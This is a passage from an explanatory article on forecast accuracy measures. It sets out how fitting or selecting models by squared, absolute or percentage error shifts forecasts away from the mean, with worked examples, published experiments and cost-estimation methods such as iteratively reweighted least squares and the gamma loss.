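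|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69-y6, stores | 4.55% | 5.15% | 1.59 | 2.49 |
| p-1, stores | 5.55% | 7.97% | 3.32 | 3.01 |
| x-9w, stores | 5.42% | 8.14% | 3.44 | 3.22 |
| 69-y6, chain | 4.57% | 5.32% | 3.81 | 3.61 |
| p-1, chain | 5.55% | 8.23% | 6.37 | 5.41 |
| x-9w, chain | 5.57% | 9.25% | 6.91 | 5.25 |
| Portuguese grades | 13.5% | 14.26% | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| Mathematics grades | 11.32% | 13.51% | 3.0 | 1.05 |
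| Forest fires | 35.2% | 37.5% | 17.00 | 16.25 |

The one exception here is 69-y6 at store level, where the percentage fit also had the lower average absolute error. Li and colleagues ran the same comparison with two variants of the model, one that uses the logarithm of the outcome and one that adds the sales of similar shoes as predictors. The other exception came from the second variant, where the squared-error fit had the lower MAPE for x-9w at store level, 7.90% against 8.90%. Across all the versions, the squared-error fit had the lower average absolute error in 23 of 24 comparisons, and the percentage fit had the lower MAPE in 23 of 24.

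The trade-off between MAPE and absolute error varies a lot across datasets. For mathematics grades, the percentage fit cut MAPE by about two percentage points but nearly tripled the average absolute error, from about one grade point to three. For x-9w stores, it cut MAPE by a third and raised the absolute error by only 7%.

A plot of the shoe forecasts shows that the percentage fit was more accurate for shoes that sold little, and the squared-error fit for shoes that sold a lot. The same split between low and high values causes the error measures to give conflicting results for the sunspot forecasts in *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting* (2026).

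The test results give a hint that the percentage fit is biased. When store forecasts are added up, random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction don't. Going from stores to the chain multiplied the percentage fit's average absolute error by 1.9 to 2.4, and the squared-error fit's by only 1.5 to 1.8. This evidence is weak because the two variants of the model don't show the same pattern. Li and colleagues could have shown whether the forecasts were biased by reporting the average signed error. Slides from the software company SAP (2016) recommend reporting it alongside any average absolute error or MAPE, and advise using squared error to find an unbiased forecast.

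### The theorem

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly each fit can do when judged by the other's loss. Write S for the total squared error of a set of forecasts, P for their total squared percentage error, and m and M for the smallest and largest actuals. Each squared percentage error is a squared error divided by y², and y² lies between m² and M². So for any forecasts at all,

S/M² ≤ P ≤ S/m².

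Now write S(pct) for the total squared error of the percentage fit, S(sq) for that of the squared-error fit, and likewise for P. Then

S(pct) ≤ M² P(pct) ≤ M² P(sq) ≤ (M²/m²) S(sq).

The first and last steps use the inequality above. The middle step holds because no other coefficients give a lower P than the percentage fit's. The same argument in the other direction gives

P(sq) ≤ S(sq)/m² ≤ S(pct)/m² ≤ (M²/m²) P(pct).

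Each fit's loss, judged by the other's measure, is therefore at most (M/m)² times the best possible. The proof uses nothing about shoes or exponentials, so it applies to any model, provided both fits choose from the same set of coefficients and minimise the plain losses. (The fits in the experiments chose different attributes and added a penalty for large coefficients, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.)

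The actual ratios are usually far below the limit. With one week at 50 and one at 150, the limit is 9. The percentage fit's forecast of 60 has 1.64 times the lowest possible squared error, and the squared-error fit's forecast of 100 has 2.78 times the lowest possible squared percentage error. For Tofallis's 18 industries, the limit is about 2,120, but the percentage line has only 1.25 times the squared error of the least squares line, while the least squares line has about 15 times the squared percentage error of the percentage line. When each line is judged by the measure the other minimizes, the percentage line does much better, even though its forecasts are 29% too low in total.

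The theorem does not establish whether fitting to squared percentage error makes forecasts too low or too high. The same proof gives the same limit for weights of y², which push the forecast above the mean.

### Whether the range of the data indicates the bias

Li and colleagues claim more for the ratio (M/m)² than the theorem supports. They describe it as an indicator of the difference between the two fits and say the share of low forecasts rises with it. Their results mostly follow this pattern, but x-9w has a slightly lower share than p-1 despite a higher ratio, and mathematics grades have a lower share than Portuguese grades despite a higher ratio.

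The ratio measures how far apart the actuals are, but the bias depends on how far apart they remain after the model has used its predictors. The three products below each have demand ranging from 10 to 1,000, so the limit is 10,000 for each.

| Demand | Mean | Percentage fit | Shortfall | Squared error compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in the quiet season and 1,000 in the busy one, and the model knows the season | 10 or 1,000 | 10 or 1,000 | none | the same |
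| 10 or 1,000 with equal chances | 505 | 10.1 | 98% | 2 times |
| 1,000, except for 10 on one day in 10,000 | 999.9 | 505 | 49% | 2,500 times |

The first product's forecast has no bias. The third product's forecast is less biased than the second's, but its bias is within a factor of four of the theorem's limit, so the limit isn't always loose.

The ratio also grows with the amount of data. If the noise is lognormal with σ = 0.2, the ratio is about 7 in a typical sample of 100 outcomes and about 49 in a typical sample of a million, but the percentage fit's long-run shortfall is 7.7% in both cases.

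Li and colleagues support the indicator with simulations based on the demand line 1,200 − 10 × price. They generated 200 datasets, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 200, and the gap between the two fits grew along with the ratio. But prices stayed between 1 and 50, so only the noise could make the ratio grow. The ratio was 3 at a standard deviation of 10 and 60.7 at 200. Without noise, it would have been about 2.9, because average demand falls from 1,190 at the lowest price to 700 at the highest.

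If prices range from 1 to 119 and there is no noise, demand falls from 1,190 to 10, and squared percentage error gives the smallest demand about 14,000 times as much weight as the largest. Both fits still return exactly the true line. The coefficient of variation of what the model leaves unexplained is a better guide to the bias than this ratio, and a forecaster can estimate that coefficient from the errors on test data.

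### Zeros and printed losses

The high ratios for the public datasets are partly an artefact of how Li and colleagues handled zeros. Some grades and many burned areas are zero, and they replaced each zero with 0.1. The ratio of 40,000 for mathematics is (20/0.1)². If they had used 1 instead, it would have been 400, the same as for the 69-y6 shoes.

Replacing the zeros also changes the forecasts. Suppose the model can't tell 20 students apart, and 19 of them score 10 and one scores 0. Their mean is 9.5. The percentage fit forecasts about 0.12 for all of them if the zero is recorded as 0.1, and 2.4 if it is recorded as 1. Either way, 19 of the 20 forecasts are too low. This may explain much of why the shares are so much higher for grades and fires than for shoes. The shoe data had no zeros because Li and colleagues kept only rows with positive sales.

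Cortez and Morais, who first used the fire data, avoided the problem by fitting to ln(area + 1) and converting the forecasts back. *Phorecaster365* has a simpler rule for evaluation, which is to report where a percentage error is undefined instead of silently substituting a constant. Li and colleagues state the constant they substitute but don't try others.

Some of the training losses they report can't be right. Grades go no higher than 20, so by the first inequality in their own proof, the average squared error can be at most 400 times the average squared percentage error. For the percentage fit to Portuguese grades, they report an average squared percentage error of 0.00062, so the average squared error can be at most about 0.25, but they report 203. The ratio of 1.09 billion for the fires is also too high. SCI2S's *Forest Fires data set* gives the largest burned area as 1,090.84, and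 with 0.1 as the smallest, the ratio of their squares is about 119 million.

Li and colleagues write that the percentage fit has the lower squared percentage error on the training data, as it should by definition, but the row for x-9w contradicts this. The average printed there for the percentage fit is 0.00012, about three times the 0.000039 of the squared-error fit. Possible explanations are a misprint, the different attributes, and the search for coefficients, which stops after a set number of steps and may not have reached the minimum. The shares of low forecasts come from the same table, so their exact values also call for some caution, although the gap between the fits has the same direction in all six rows.

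### When each fit has the better claim

If outcomes vary by the same number of units whether they are large or small, squared error is the better choice. Least squares is then the most precise unbiased linear method, by the Gauss–Markov theorem, while the percentage fit adds bias and more random error. Li and colleagues' simulated demand line is an example, because its noise has the same standard deviation at every price.

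Real data often vary in proportion to their size. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) argues that RMSE is useful only if the expected squared error is the same for every case, which is rarely true when the cases span several orders of magnitude. *SPADE-S* (2025), which presents a forecasting model for sparse data, proves that if every series has the same relative error, the weight of each series in the total squared error grows with the square of its size, so a product that sells 1,000 counts 10,000 times as much as one that sells 10.

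Forecasters of financial volatility also worry about a few extreme days, so they commonly switch to average absolute error or proportional error, according to *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025).

Fitting by squared error still estimates the mean in these cases, but with more random error. To see how this trades off against the low bias of squared percentage error, suppose a company forecasts sales in each place as b × population. It has data for 90 towns and 10 cities, and each city has 100 times the population of a town. Sales have multiplicative noise with coefficient of variation c.

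The squared-error fit in effect estimates b from the 10 cities alone, so its random error is about c/√10. The percentage fit uses all 100 places and has a random error of c/√100, but its estimate of b is too low by about 2c². The table shows the typical error, combining random error and bias, as a percentage of the true b. The right-hand columns are for a hundred times as much data.

| Noise (c) | 100 places, squared error | 100 places, percentage | 10,000 places, squared error | 10,000 places, percentage |
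|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 8% | 0.6% | 8% |

With 100 places, the percentage fit is closer to the truth when the noise is below about 15%, and with 10,000 places, when it is below about 1.5%. More generally, if there are n places and the squared-error fit effectively uses one in k of them, the percentage fit is closer when the noise level c satisfies c² < (k − 1)/(4n). The percentage fit therefore suits small datasets with little noise and a wide range of sizes.

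If the noise had the same standard deviation in units everywhere, the squared-error fit would be much more precise. As long as that noise was small compared with a town's sales, the percentage fit's random error would be about 30 times as large, because it would rely mostly on the towns, where the noise is largest relative to sales.

Physical scientists still choose the percentage loss for these reasons. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains a neural network to predict critical heat flux, the heat flow at which boiling suddenly stops cooling a surface well. Relative error is what matters in that problem, so the paper minimises the square root of the average squared percentage error, which is equivalent to minimising the average itself.

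### Squared error in large neural networks

Squared error's advantage also depends on the computer finding the fit with the smallest error. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TranSUN*, tested this at the e-commerce company Alibaba, with neural networks that predict quantities such as the value of an order. They tried eight known distributions, drawing outcomes from one at a time, and a squared-error fit came within 0.7% of the true mean for all eight.

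On real, heavily skewed data, the squared-error fit did much worse. Its total forecast was off by 11% on a dataset of how long people spend on search sessions, and by 33% on a test drawn from about 133 million orders. Yu and colleagues blame poor convergence, meaning that training did not settle near the minimum. The squared-error fit also did not have the lowest squared error on the test data, since their own method had an RMSE about 7% lower on the orders.

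That method first trains a network to predict the logarithm of the outcome by squared error, which trains smoothly but gives low forecasts. A second network then predicts the ratio of the actual outcome to the first forecast, and the final forecast is the first forecast multiplied by this predicted ratio. Because the first forecast does not depend on how the actual outcome turned out, the final forecast estimates the mean outcome.

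Yu and colleagues then inverted the ratio, so that the second network predicted the first forecast divided by the actual value. Dividing the first forecast by this predicted factor gives a final forecast that estimates the harmonic mean. On the search sessions, the error in the total rose from 1.2% to 12.9%. The average absolute error rose by only about 1%, so a forecaster looking only at that measure would have seen almost no difference.

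In a separate test, they kept the second network as it was and trained the first with squared percentage error instead of squared error. In theory the second step removes any bias left by the first, but the error in the total rose from 1.2% to 10.8%.

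## Absolute error and absolute percentage error

Businesses mostly judge forecasts by absolute percentage error, and a forecaster can also fit a model to it directly. Because the error isn't squared, the target is a median instead of a mean. Dividing by the actual value still lowers the target, but unlike with squared percentage error, the result is occasionally above the mean.

### From the mean to the median

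Raising a forecast f by a small amount increases the absolute error by that amount for outcomes below f and reduces it by that amount for outcomes above f. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected absolute error when more than half of the probability lies above f, and lowering it does so when more than half lies below. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median.

The median minimizes average absolute error because it depends on how many outcomes fall on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If a product sells 10 on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth, a forecast of 10, the median, has an average absolute error of 10, while a forecast of 20, the mean, has one of 16. If sales on the fifth day rose to 600, the mean would rise to 128 and the median would still be 10. This makes absolute error attractive when a few records are wrong or highly unusual.

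With absolute percentage error, raising f by one unit adds 1/y for an outcome y below f and takes away 1/y for an outcome above it. Writing p for the probability of each outcome, the best forecast is the point where

sum of p/y over the outcomes below = sum of p/y over the outcomes above.

The forecast that minimizes expected absolute percentage error is the median of the distribution after each probability is multiplied by 1/y and rescaled. Gneiting's theorem about weighted losses gives the same result. For squared percentage error, the weights are 1/y² and the minimizing forecast is the mean of the reweighted distribution.

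In the running example, weights of 1/50 and 1/150 change the probabilities of 50 and 150 from equal to 75% and 25%. The best forecast is 50 because it now has more than half the probability. Its average absolute percentage error is 33%, compared with 40% for a forecast of 60 and 67% for the mean, 100.

Minimizing absolute percentage error gives a forecast of 50 here, lower than the 60 from squared percentage error. With squared percentage error, each unit the forecast is lowered adds more error than the last when demand is 150, because the miss keeps growing. At 60, this increase matches the reduction in error when demand is 50. With absolute percentage error, lowering the forecast by one unit anywhere between 150 and 50 reduces the error by 1/50 when demand is 50 and increases it by only 1/150 when demand is 150, so the total error keeps falling until the forecast reaches 50.

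### The target can't exceed the median, but it can exceed the mean

Absolute percentage error weights each outcome by 1 divided by its value, so outcomes below the median count more than those above it. The forecast that minimizes the expected error is therefore at or below the median.

The median can lie above the mean, and so can the best forecast under absolute percentage error. Suppose a theatre with 100 seats sells out nine nights in ten and sells 50 seats on the tenth. The mean is 95, but the best forecast under both absolute error and absolute percentage error is 100, because sold-out nights hold most of the probability even after absolute percentage error gives more weight to the smaller outcome. The best forecast under squared percentage error is 84.6, consistent with the proof that it never exceeds the mean.

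For outcomes skewed to the right, which is the usual shape for sales, the median is below the mean and both effects push the same way. The lognormal distribution shows how they add up. Multiplying a lognormal density by 1/y lowers the mean of its logarithm by σ² and leaves the variance alone, so the reweighted median is the old median times exp(−σ²). The four targets are:

- squared error: median × exp(0.5σ²), which is the mean
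- absolute error: the median
- absolute percentage error: median × exp(−σ²)
- squared percentage error: median × exp(−1.5σ²)

For a lognormal outcome with little noise, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean. The forecasts that minimize expected absolute error, absolute percentage error and squared percentage error are below the mean by fractions of about 0.5c², 1.5c² and 2c², where c is the coefficient of variation. Switching from squared to absolute percentage error therefore removes only about a quarter of the bias. Absolute error also biases forecasts, even though it involves no division. It targets the median, which is 29% below the mean at c = 1.

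Other distributions give different gaps, and sometimes a different order.

| Outcome | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Squared percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, mean 100, standard deviation 50 | 100 | 89.4 | 71.6 | 64.0 |
| Gamma, mean 100, standard deviation 50 | 100 | 91.8 | 66.9 | 50 |
| Anything from 80 to 120, equally likely | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
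| Theatre seats | 95 | 100 | 100 | 84.6 |
| Roll of a die | 3.5 | 3 to 4 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 50 or 150, equally likely | 100 | 50 to 150 | 50 | 60 |

Where the table gives a range, every forecast in it is equally good.

When outcomes fall in clumps, a small change in their probabilities can cause a large jump in the forecast that minimizes expected absolute percentage error. Suppose demand is still either 50 or 150. If the chance of 150 is 74%, the mean is 124 and the best forecast by this measure is 50, which is 74 below the mean. If the chance is 76%, the mean is 126 and the best forecast is 150, which is 24 above the mean.

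Rare low outcomes can also make the best forecast under absolute percentage error jump. If the running example includes a 1% chance that demand is 1, the best forecast under squared percentage error falls from 60 to 2.3. Under absolute percentage error it stays at 50, because the rare outcome has only 43% of the reweighted probability. At a 2% chance, that share passes one half and the forecast drops to 1.

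### Fitting a line to absolute percentage errors

The absolute percentage error is the absolute error multiplied by 1/y, which is a known number for past data. de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, use this to show that minimising MAPE is the same as minimising absolute error with weights of 1/y. Any median regression program that accepts weights, such as the quantreg package for R, can therefore minimise MAPE.

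No formula gives the coefficients directly, as one does for percentage least squares. For a straight line, the computer solves a *linear program*, which means minimising a sum under rules that contain no squares or products of unknowns. Give each observation two non-negative numbers, u for the amount by which the forecast is too high and v for the amount by which it is too low. The task is then to

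minimise the sum of (u + v)/y, subject to a + bx − y = u − v for every observation.

In the best solution, u and v are never both above zero for the same observation, because lowering both by the same amount would keep the equation true and reduce the sum. So u + v equals the absolute error.

Ice cream sales in the four weeks were 50 and 150 at 10 degrees, and 100 and 300 at 20 degrees. Fitting by absolute percentage error gives a line through the lower value at each temperature.

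| Line fitted by | Forecast at 10 degrees | Forecast at 20 degrees | Total forecast (actual 600) | Total absolute error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | 200 | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| Squared percentage error | 60 | 120 | 360 | 300 | 40% |
| Absolute percentage error | 50 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 33% |

The total absolute error is 300 for all three lines, and for any other line that stays between the two actuals at each temperature. On these data, a forecast with no bias therefore has the same total absolute error as one that is half the average.

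Such ties can also happen with absolute percentage error. De Myttenaere and his co-authors give an example in which the outcome is 1, 2 or 3 with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. Dividing each chance by its outcome gives weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the lowest outcome has as much weight as the other two combined. Every forecast from 1 to 2 then has an average error of 40%. The paper uses the midpoint, 1.5, by convention, but a program may return any value in the range.

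The paper also proves a consistency theorem. If actuals never fall below some positive number, and the family of models grows at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the MAPE of the fitted model converges to the lowest MAPE that any model could achieve. The theorem does not guarantee that the forecasts converge to the mean.

Outcomes near zero cause fewer problems for absolute percentage error than for squared percentage error. A positive forecast has a finite expected absolute percentage error if E[1/Y] is finite, but its expected squared percentage error is finite only if E[1/Y²] is finite too. Suppose the probability of an outcome below ε is ε² for small ε. Then E[1/Y] is finite and E[1/Y²] is not, so the best forecast is positive under absolute percentage error and zero under squared percentage error. If the probability is ε instead, the best forecast is zero under both.

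De Myttenaere and colleagues compared the two fits on simulated data, using noisy points around a wavy curve and raising the whole curve by a constant. They fitted flexible curves to 1,000 points, once by minimizing absolute error and once by minimizing absolute percentage error, and tested them on 1,000 more. When the constant was zero or small, some actual values were negative, so each percentage error is the error divided by the absolute value of the actual.

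| Constant added | MAPE when fitted by absolute error | MAPE when fitted by absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128.6% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 187.8% | 100.1% |
| 0.5 | 72.3% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 39.5% |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 2.39% | 2.40% |
| 100 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

The percentage fit has a clearly lower MAPE only in the top four rows, partly because its forecasts stay close to zero. Scores of 94.1% and 100.1% are little or no better than the 100% that a forecast of zero always gets. In the lower rows, the noise is small relative to the actuals, so the two targets are nearly equal and the choice of loss stops mattering. The percentage fit had the lower MAPE for only four of the ten constants tested, although the paper says it did in most cases.

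### Why a forecast of 0.05 can beat the true mean

Gneiting's simulation of 100,000 days takes this to an extreme. Each day's asset value is the square of a bell-shaped random number with mean zero and variance σ². The variance changes daily:

σ² = 0.20 × yesterday's value + 0.75 × yesterday's σ² + 0.05.

The true mean for the day is σ², which averages 1 in the long run. The statistician forecasts σ², the optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. "Mr. Bayes" issues whichever forecast is best for the loss function in use.

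| Forecaster | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average absolute percentage error (1 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error because the outcomes are skewed. The median is only 0.455σ², so the mean, σ², is too high on about 68% of days. On an average day, when σ² = 1, the mean is 0.545 above the median and the pessimist's forecast is 0.405 below it, and the two forecasts happen to have almost the same expected absolute error. Knowing σ² still reduces absolute error if the forecaster uses it to forecast the median, as Mr. Bayes does.

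Under absolute percentage error, knowing about the asset does not help. Some outcomes are so close to zero that a few days dominate the average, and on those days the percentage error is roughly the forecast divided by a tiny outcome. Scores are therefore nearly proportional to forecasts. The optimist's forecast of 5 is 100 times the pessimist's forecast of 0.05, and the optimist's score is also 100 times the pessimist's. Because the expected score is infinite, another run of 100,000 days could give quite different scores, although the ranking would be the same.

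Few products have sales concentrated so close to zero, so the effect in the last column is larger than it would be for ordinary sales. The absolute-error column is more relevant to business data because the effect it shows requires only strong skew.

### Choosing between finished models

Selecting a model by an error measure pulls the forecasts towards that measure's target, just as fitting to it does. A company that fits every model by least squares can therefore still end up with low forecasts if it keeps the model with the lowest MAPE. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) criticises the common belief that the target of a loss matters only during fitting.

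Suppose demand is lognormal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, and four methods each forecast a constant.

| Forecast | MAPE | Average absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | 46.5% | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| 89.4 (the median) | 40.6% | 36.3 | 51.1 |
| 71.6 | 36.3% | 39.5 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 43.7% | 52.1 | 70.7 |

A method that forecasts half of mean demand has a lower MAPE than one that forecasts the mean exactly, as does any constant forecast from about 47 to just under 100. Absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, which is 11% below the mean. Of the three measures, only RMSE is lowest when the forecast is the mean.

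When methods are compared by MAPE, a longer test period makes the wrong choice more likely. In the running example, let one method always forecast 100 and another always forecast 80. In a week with demand of 50, the forecast of 80 has the lower percentage error by 40 points, and in a week with demand of 150, the forecast of 100 has the lower one by 13.3 points. MAPE selects 100 only if high weeks outnumber low weeks by more than three to one. This happens in about 5% of ten-week tests and practically never in hundred-week tests. Squared error selects 100 in about 62% of ten-week tests and in more than 97% of hundred-week tests. Absolute error selects 100 if high weeks are more common and 80 if low weeks are, so it is equally likely to select either method however long the test lasts.

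Software engineers had for years used MAPE, which they called the *mean magnitude of relative error* (MMRE), to compare models that predict quantities such as the work a project will take. *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE* (Foss, Stensrud and colleagues, 2003) tested it on simulated data, where the best model is known, and found that MMRE does not always select that model. This cast doubt on earlier comparisons. The 2002 working paper of the same name went further, calling the conclusions of the previous 15 to 25 years unreliable and advising against using MMRE to compare models at all. The journal version's milder claim is safer, because MMRE can pick the right model when the candidates have similar bias or when one is far more accurate than the rest.

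Tofallis's 2015 paper on model selection also reports simulations in which noise multiplies the expected value. In these, MAPE was far worse at selecting models than a measure based on the logarithm of forecast divided by actual. Tofallis argues that models fitted by MAPE do not predict a simple statistic, which limits theoretical analysis of them. Gneiting identifies the statistic as a reweighted median, but a manager would struggle to find a use for it. Tofallis's example of the 18 industries shows the selection problem, since the line with the much lower MAPE was 29% too low in total.

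Besides favoring low forecasts, MAPE counts every area equally, so one tiny area can outweigh improvements everywhere else. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* compares three sets of predictions for areas of different sizes. In the baseline, every area has a percentage error of 2. In the second set, the error grows in the smallest area and shrinks everywhere else, and MAPE rises to 2.5. In the third, most errors shrink but the largest area gets much worse, and MAPE falls to 1.97. A loss that gives large areas more influence ranks the three sets in the opposite order.

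### Forecasters who know how they are scored

Forecasters can also adjust their predictions to suit the measure used to judge them, as in McKenzie's model, where they lower their predictions. With the lognormal demand above, a forecaster who believes that the mean is 100 can cut the expected percentage error from 46.5% to 36.3% by reporting 72. The forecaster can do this without being dishonest if the company asked only for "a forecast" and announced that it would score by MAPE.

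According to SAS, forecasters whose only goal is to minimize average percentage error will forecast too low on purpose, and their company may run short of stock and serve its customers badly. If demand for a product follows the roll of a die, always forecasting 1, 2 or 3 gives an average percentage error of 59%, 52% or 61% respectively, while the unbiased forecast of 3.5 gives 71%.

McKenzie's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often forecasters shade their forecasts. Shading by the right amount requires some idea of how uncertain demand is. The businesses Patrick Bower studied overforecast whichever error measure they used, which suggests that other pressures can be stronger. Automated selection is more exposed to this bias than human judgement, because software that ranks methods by MAPE applies the measure to every product.

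### Benchmarks and scaled errors

Hewamalage and colleagues complain that machine-learning papers still treat MAPE as a generic error measure for time series, even for series whose values lie between −1 and 1, where dividing by the actual value makes little sense. Among recent papers, the 2026 study of emergency calls still reports MAPE, while *Foundation or Formula* reports both MAPE and a scaled absolute error.

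If the divisor in a scaled absolute error comes from past data, it is fixed before the outcome is known, so low outcomes get no extra weight. Within each series, the target is again the plain median. For lognormal outcomes, this removes roughly 1c² of MAPE's 1.5c² bias, and the rest is the gap between the median and the mean.

That gap is widest for products that often sell nothing. Suppose a spare part sells zero units on six days out of ten and 10 units on the other four, so the mean is 4. Always forecasting zero gives an average absolute error of 4, while always forecasting the mean gives 4.8. Scaling divides both errors by the same number, so a benchmark that uses scaled absolute error would rank the zero forecast above the mean forecast. Reporting bias for each series, as *Phorecaster365* does, would show that the zero forecast is on average 4 units a day too low.

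## Other ways to measure relative error and where each one aims

A forecaster can measure relative error without dividing by the actual. If demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, its mean is 100, but minimizing squared percentage error gives a forecast of 60 and minimizing absolute percentage error gives 50. Other losses that also treat a miss of 10 on 100 like a miss of 100 on 1,000 give 86.6, 100, 125 or 150. Dividing by the actual pulls the forecast down, and a different divisor can remove or reverse that effect.

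### Dividing by the forecast

Suppose the forecaster divides the error by the forecast instead. The loss is ((f − y)/f)², or (1 − y/f)², and its average over the possible outcomes is

expected loss = 1 − 2E[Y]/f + E[Y²]/f².

This is a parabola in 1/f, with its lowest point at 1/f = E[Y]/E[Y²]. The best forecast is therefore

f = E[Y²]/E[Y] = mean × (1 + c²),

where the second form follows because E[Y²] is the squared mean plus the variance. In the running example E[Y²] is 12,500, so the best forecast is 125. Its expected loss is 0.20, against 0.25 for a forecast of 100.

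Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual, then squaring, makes the best forecast too high. For any distribution, it exceeds the mean by a fraction c², where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For small c, that is about half the shortfall from squared percentage error. The loss from an overforecast never exceeds 1, but a forecast of 10 for an actual of 40 gives a loss of 9. Rare high outcomes can therefore raise the best forecast sharply, as rare low ones lower it under squared percentage error. If demand has a 1% chance of being 1,500 and is otherwise 50 or 150 as before, the mean is 114 and the best forecast is 306. Without the squaring, the best forecast is the median after weighting each outcome by its size, which is 150 in the running example.

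This loss is familiar to cost analysts, who use formulas called cost-estimating relationships to predict what a satellite or missile will cost from features such as its weight. In the 1990s, Book and Young recommended fitting these formulas by dividing each error by the estimate, a method they named *minimum percentage error*. Goldberg and Touw (2003), in *Statistical Methods for Learning Curves and Cost Analysis*, advise against it because it is biased, even in large samples. Fitting can lower the loss by bringing the estimates closer to the actual costs or by inflating the estimates in the denominator, and the best fit does some of both.

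They tested this on simulated production runs, where unit costs fall as the factory gains experience. Each run had 5 to 200 batches, the baseline noise was 15%, and they repeated each case 3,000 times. Minimum percentage error overestimated the cost of the first unit in every experiment, even with many batches, and the bias grew when they doubled the noise. The estimated rate of learning was biased only in small samples. This fits the formula, because with multiplicative noise the loss multiplies the whole curve by 1 + c² without changing its shape.

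In real data, the bias can be large or too small to detect. According to Goldberg and Touw, Book and Young reported biases of up to 29% and typically about 8%, which match what the formula gives for noise of 54% and 28%. For eight batches of a real missile, the noise was about 14%, so the expected bias is about 2%. Goldberg and Touw found no sign of it, but the methods they tried disagreed about the first unit's cost by up to 20%, so they could not have detected a 2% bias.

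Book and Young defended the method because it leaves a smaller total squared percentage error than the alternatives. Goldberg and Touw replied that a complicated enough polynomial can bring that total to zero and still be useless for predicting the next batch.

They also left for future researchers the question of whether dividing by the actual instead of the estimate would remove the bias. It reverses the bias and, for small noise, doubles its size. In his 2008 paper, Tofallis quotes their explanation of the inflation and says the problem does not arise when the divisor is the actual, but that is true only of inflation. He also argues that, in cost estimation, the people paying the costs will care more about the error relative to what they actually paid than relative to what the model predicted. He gives the example of a salary bonus predicted at $10,000 that turns out to be $5,000, where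 the error is 100% of the actual but only 50% of the prediction. That is a fair reason to report errors relative to the actual, but both divisors bias a fit. Jose found the same opposition between the two divisors in a comparison of ways to combine stock price forecasts, where rules that gave high estimates ranked better when the error was divided by the forecast.

Book and Lao kept the loss and added a condition, that the errors divided by the estimates must average zero. In the running example this gives the mean, 100, because that is the only constant forecast that meets the condition. For any model whose forecasts can all be scaled together, the result is exactly the minimum-percentage-error curve multiplied by the factor that meets the condition. Hu (2007) warns in *Why ZMPE When You Can MUPE?* that the search can easily get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, especially for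 complicated formulas, and that the method gives no significance levels for the coefficients.

### Holding the weights still

The method Hu prefers has two names, *iteratively reweighted least squares* and *minimum unbiased percentage error*. It divides by the forecast too, but by a forecast from the previous round:

1. Fit the model by ordinary least squares and record its forecasts.
2. Divide each error by the recorded forecast, and choose new coefficients that minimise the sum of the squares. The recorded forecasts do not change during this step.
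3. Record the new forecasts and repeat step 2 until the coefficients stop changing.

The formula differs only slightly from the one for minimum percentage error, but it leads to a different forecast. In the running example, if the divisor moves with the forecast, raising the forecast from 100 to 101 lowers the average loss from 0.25 to 0.245 because the divisor is larger, so the computer raises the forecast. If the divisor stays at 100, the same change raises the average loss from 0.25 to 0.2501, so 100 is the best forecast.

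The procedure aims at the mean because each round is an ordinary weighted regression whose weights depend on a case's expected size, not on whether its outcome happened to be high or low. In Goldberg and Touw's simulations, it converged to the true values, and they recommend it along with a regression on logarithms. They object to the word "unbiased" in the procedure's second name, since small samples can still show some bias. For the simplest formula, cost = b × weight, Hu (2017) notes that reweighting and the Book–Lao condition give the same b, the plain average of cost divided by weight.

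Reweighting needs the model to have the right shape, and Tofallis's 18 industries show what can happen otherwise. Repeating the steps on his data until the coefficients settle gives

Sales = 13,300 + 34.2 × R&D, approximately.

The ratio of actual to forecast averages 1, as it must for this method, but the forecasts add up to about 2.12 million, 31% above actual sales. The line fitted to squared percentage error was 29% below. Sales flatten out as research spending grows, which a straight line can't follow. Reweighting gives the most influence to industries with low forecasts, so the line follows their steep rise in sales and is too high where research spending is highest. The forecast for the industry that spends the most is about 465,000, but its actual sales were 175,026.

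### The gamma loss

Book and Lao had one more objection to reweighting. Minimum percentage error minimises something, but it was not clear to them that the limit of a repeated procedure was optimal by any relevant criterion. Goldberg and Touw found the criterion. When the steps have settled, the coefficients satisfy

Σ (f − y)/f² × (rate of change of f) = 0 for every coefficient,

and that is also the condition for the lowest value of Σ(y/f + ln f). Subtracting ln y + 1 from each term changes nothing about the best coefficients, and it turns the sum into a proper loss that is zero for a perfect forecast:

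gamma loss = y/f − ln(y/f) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of actual to forecast, so it is the same in dollars and in cents, and a 10% overforecast gives the same loss for a small product as for a large one. Its expected value is E[Y]/f + ln f plus terms that don't involve f. The slope is −E[Y]/f² + 1/f, which is zero when f = E[Y]. The best forecast under this loss is therefore the mean, 100 in the running example, assuming only that the averages are finite.

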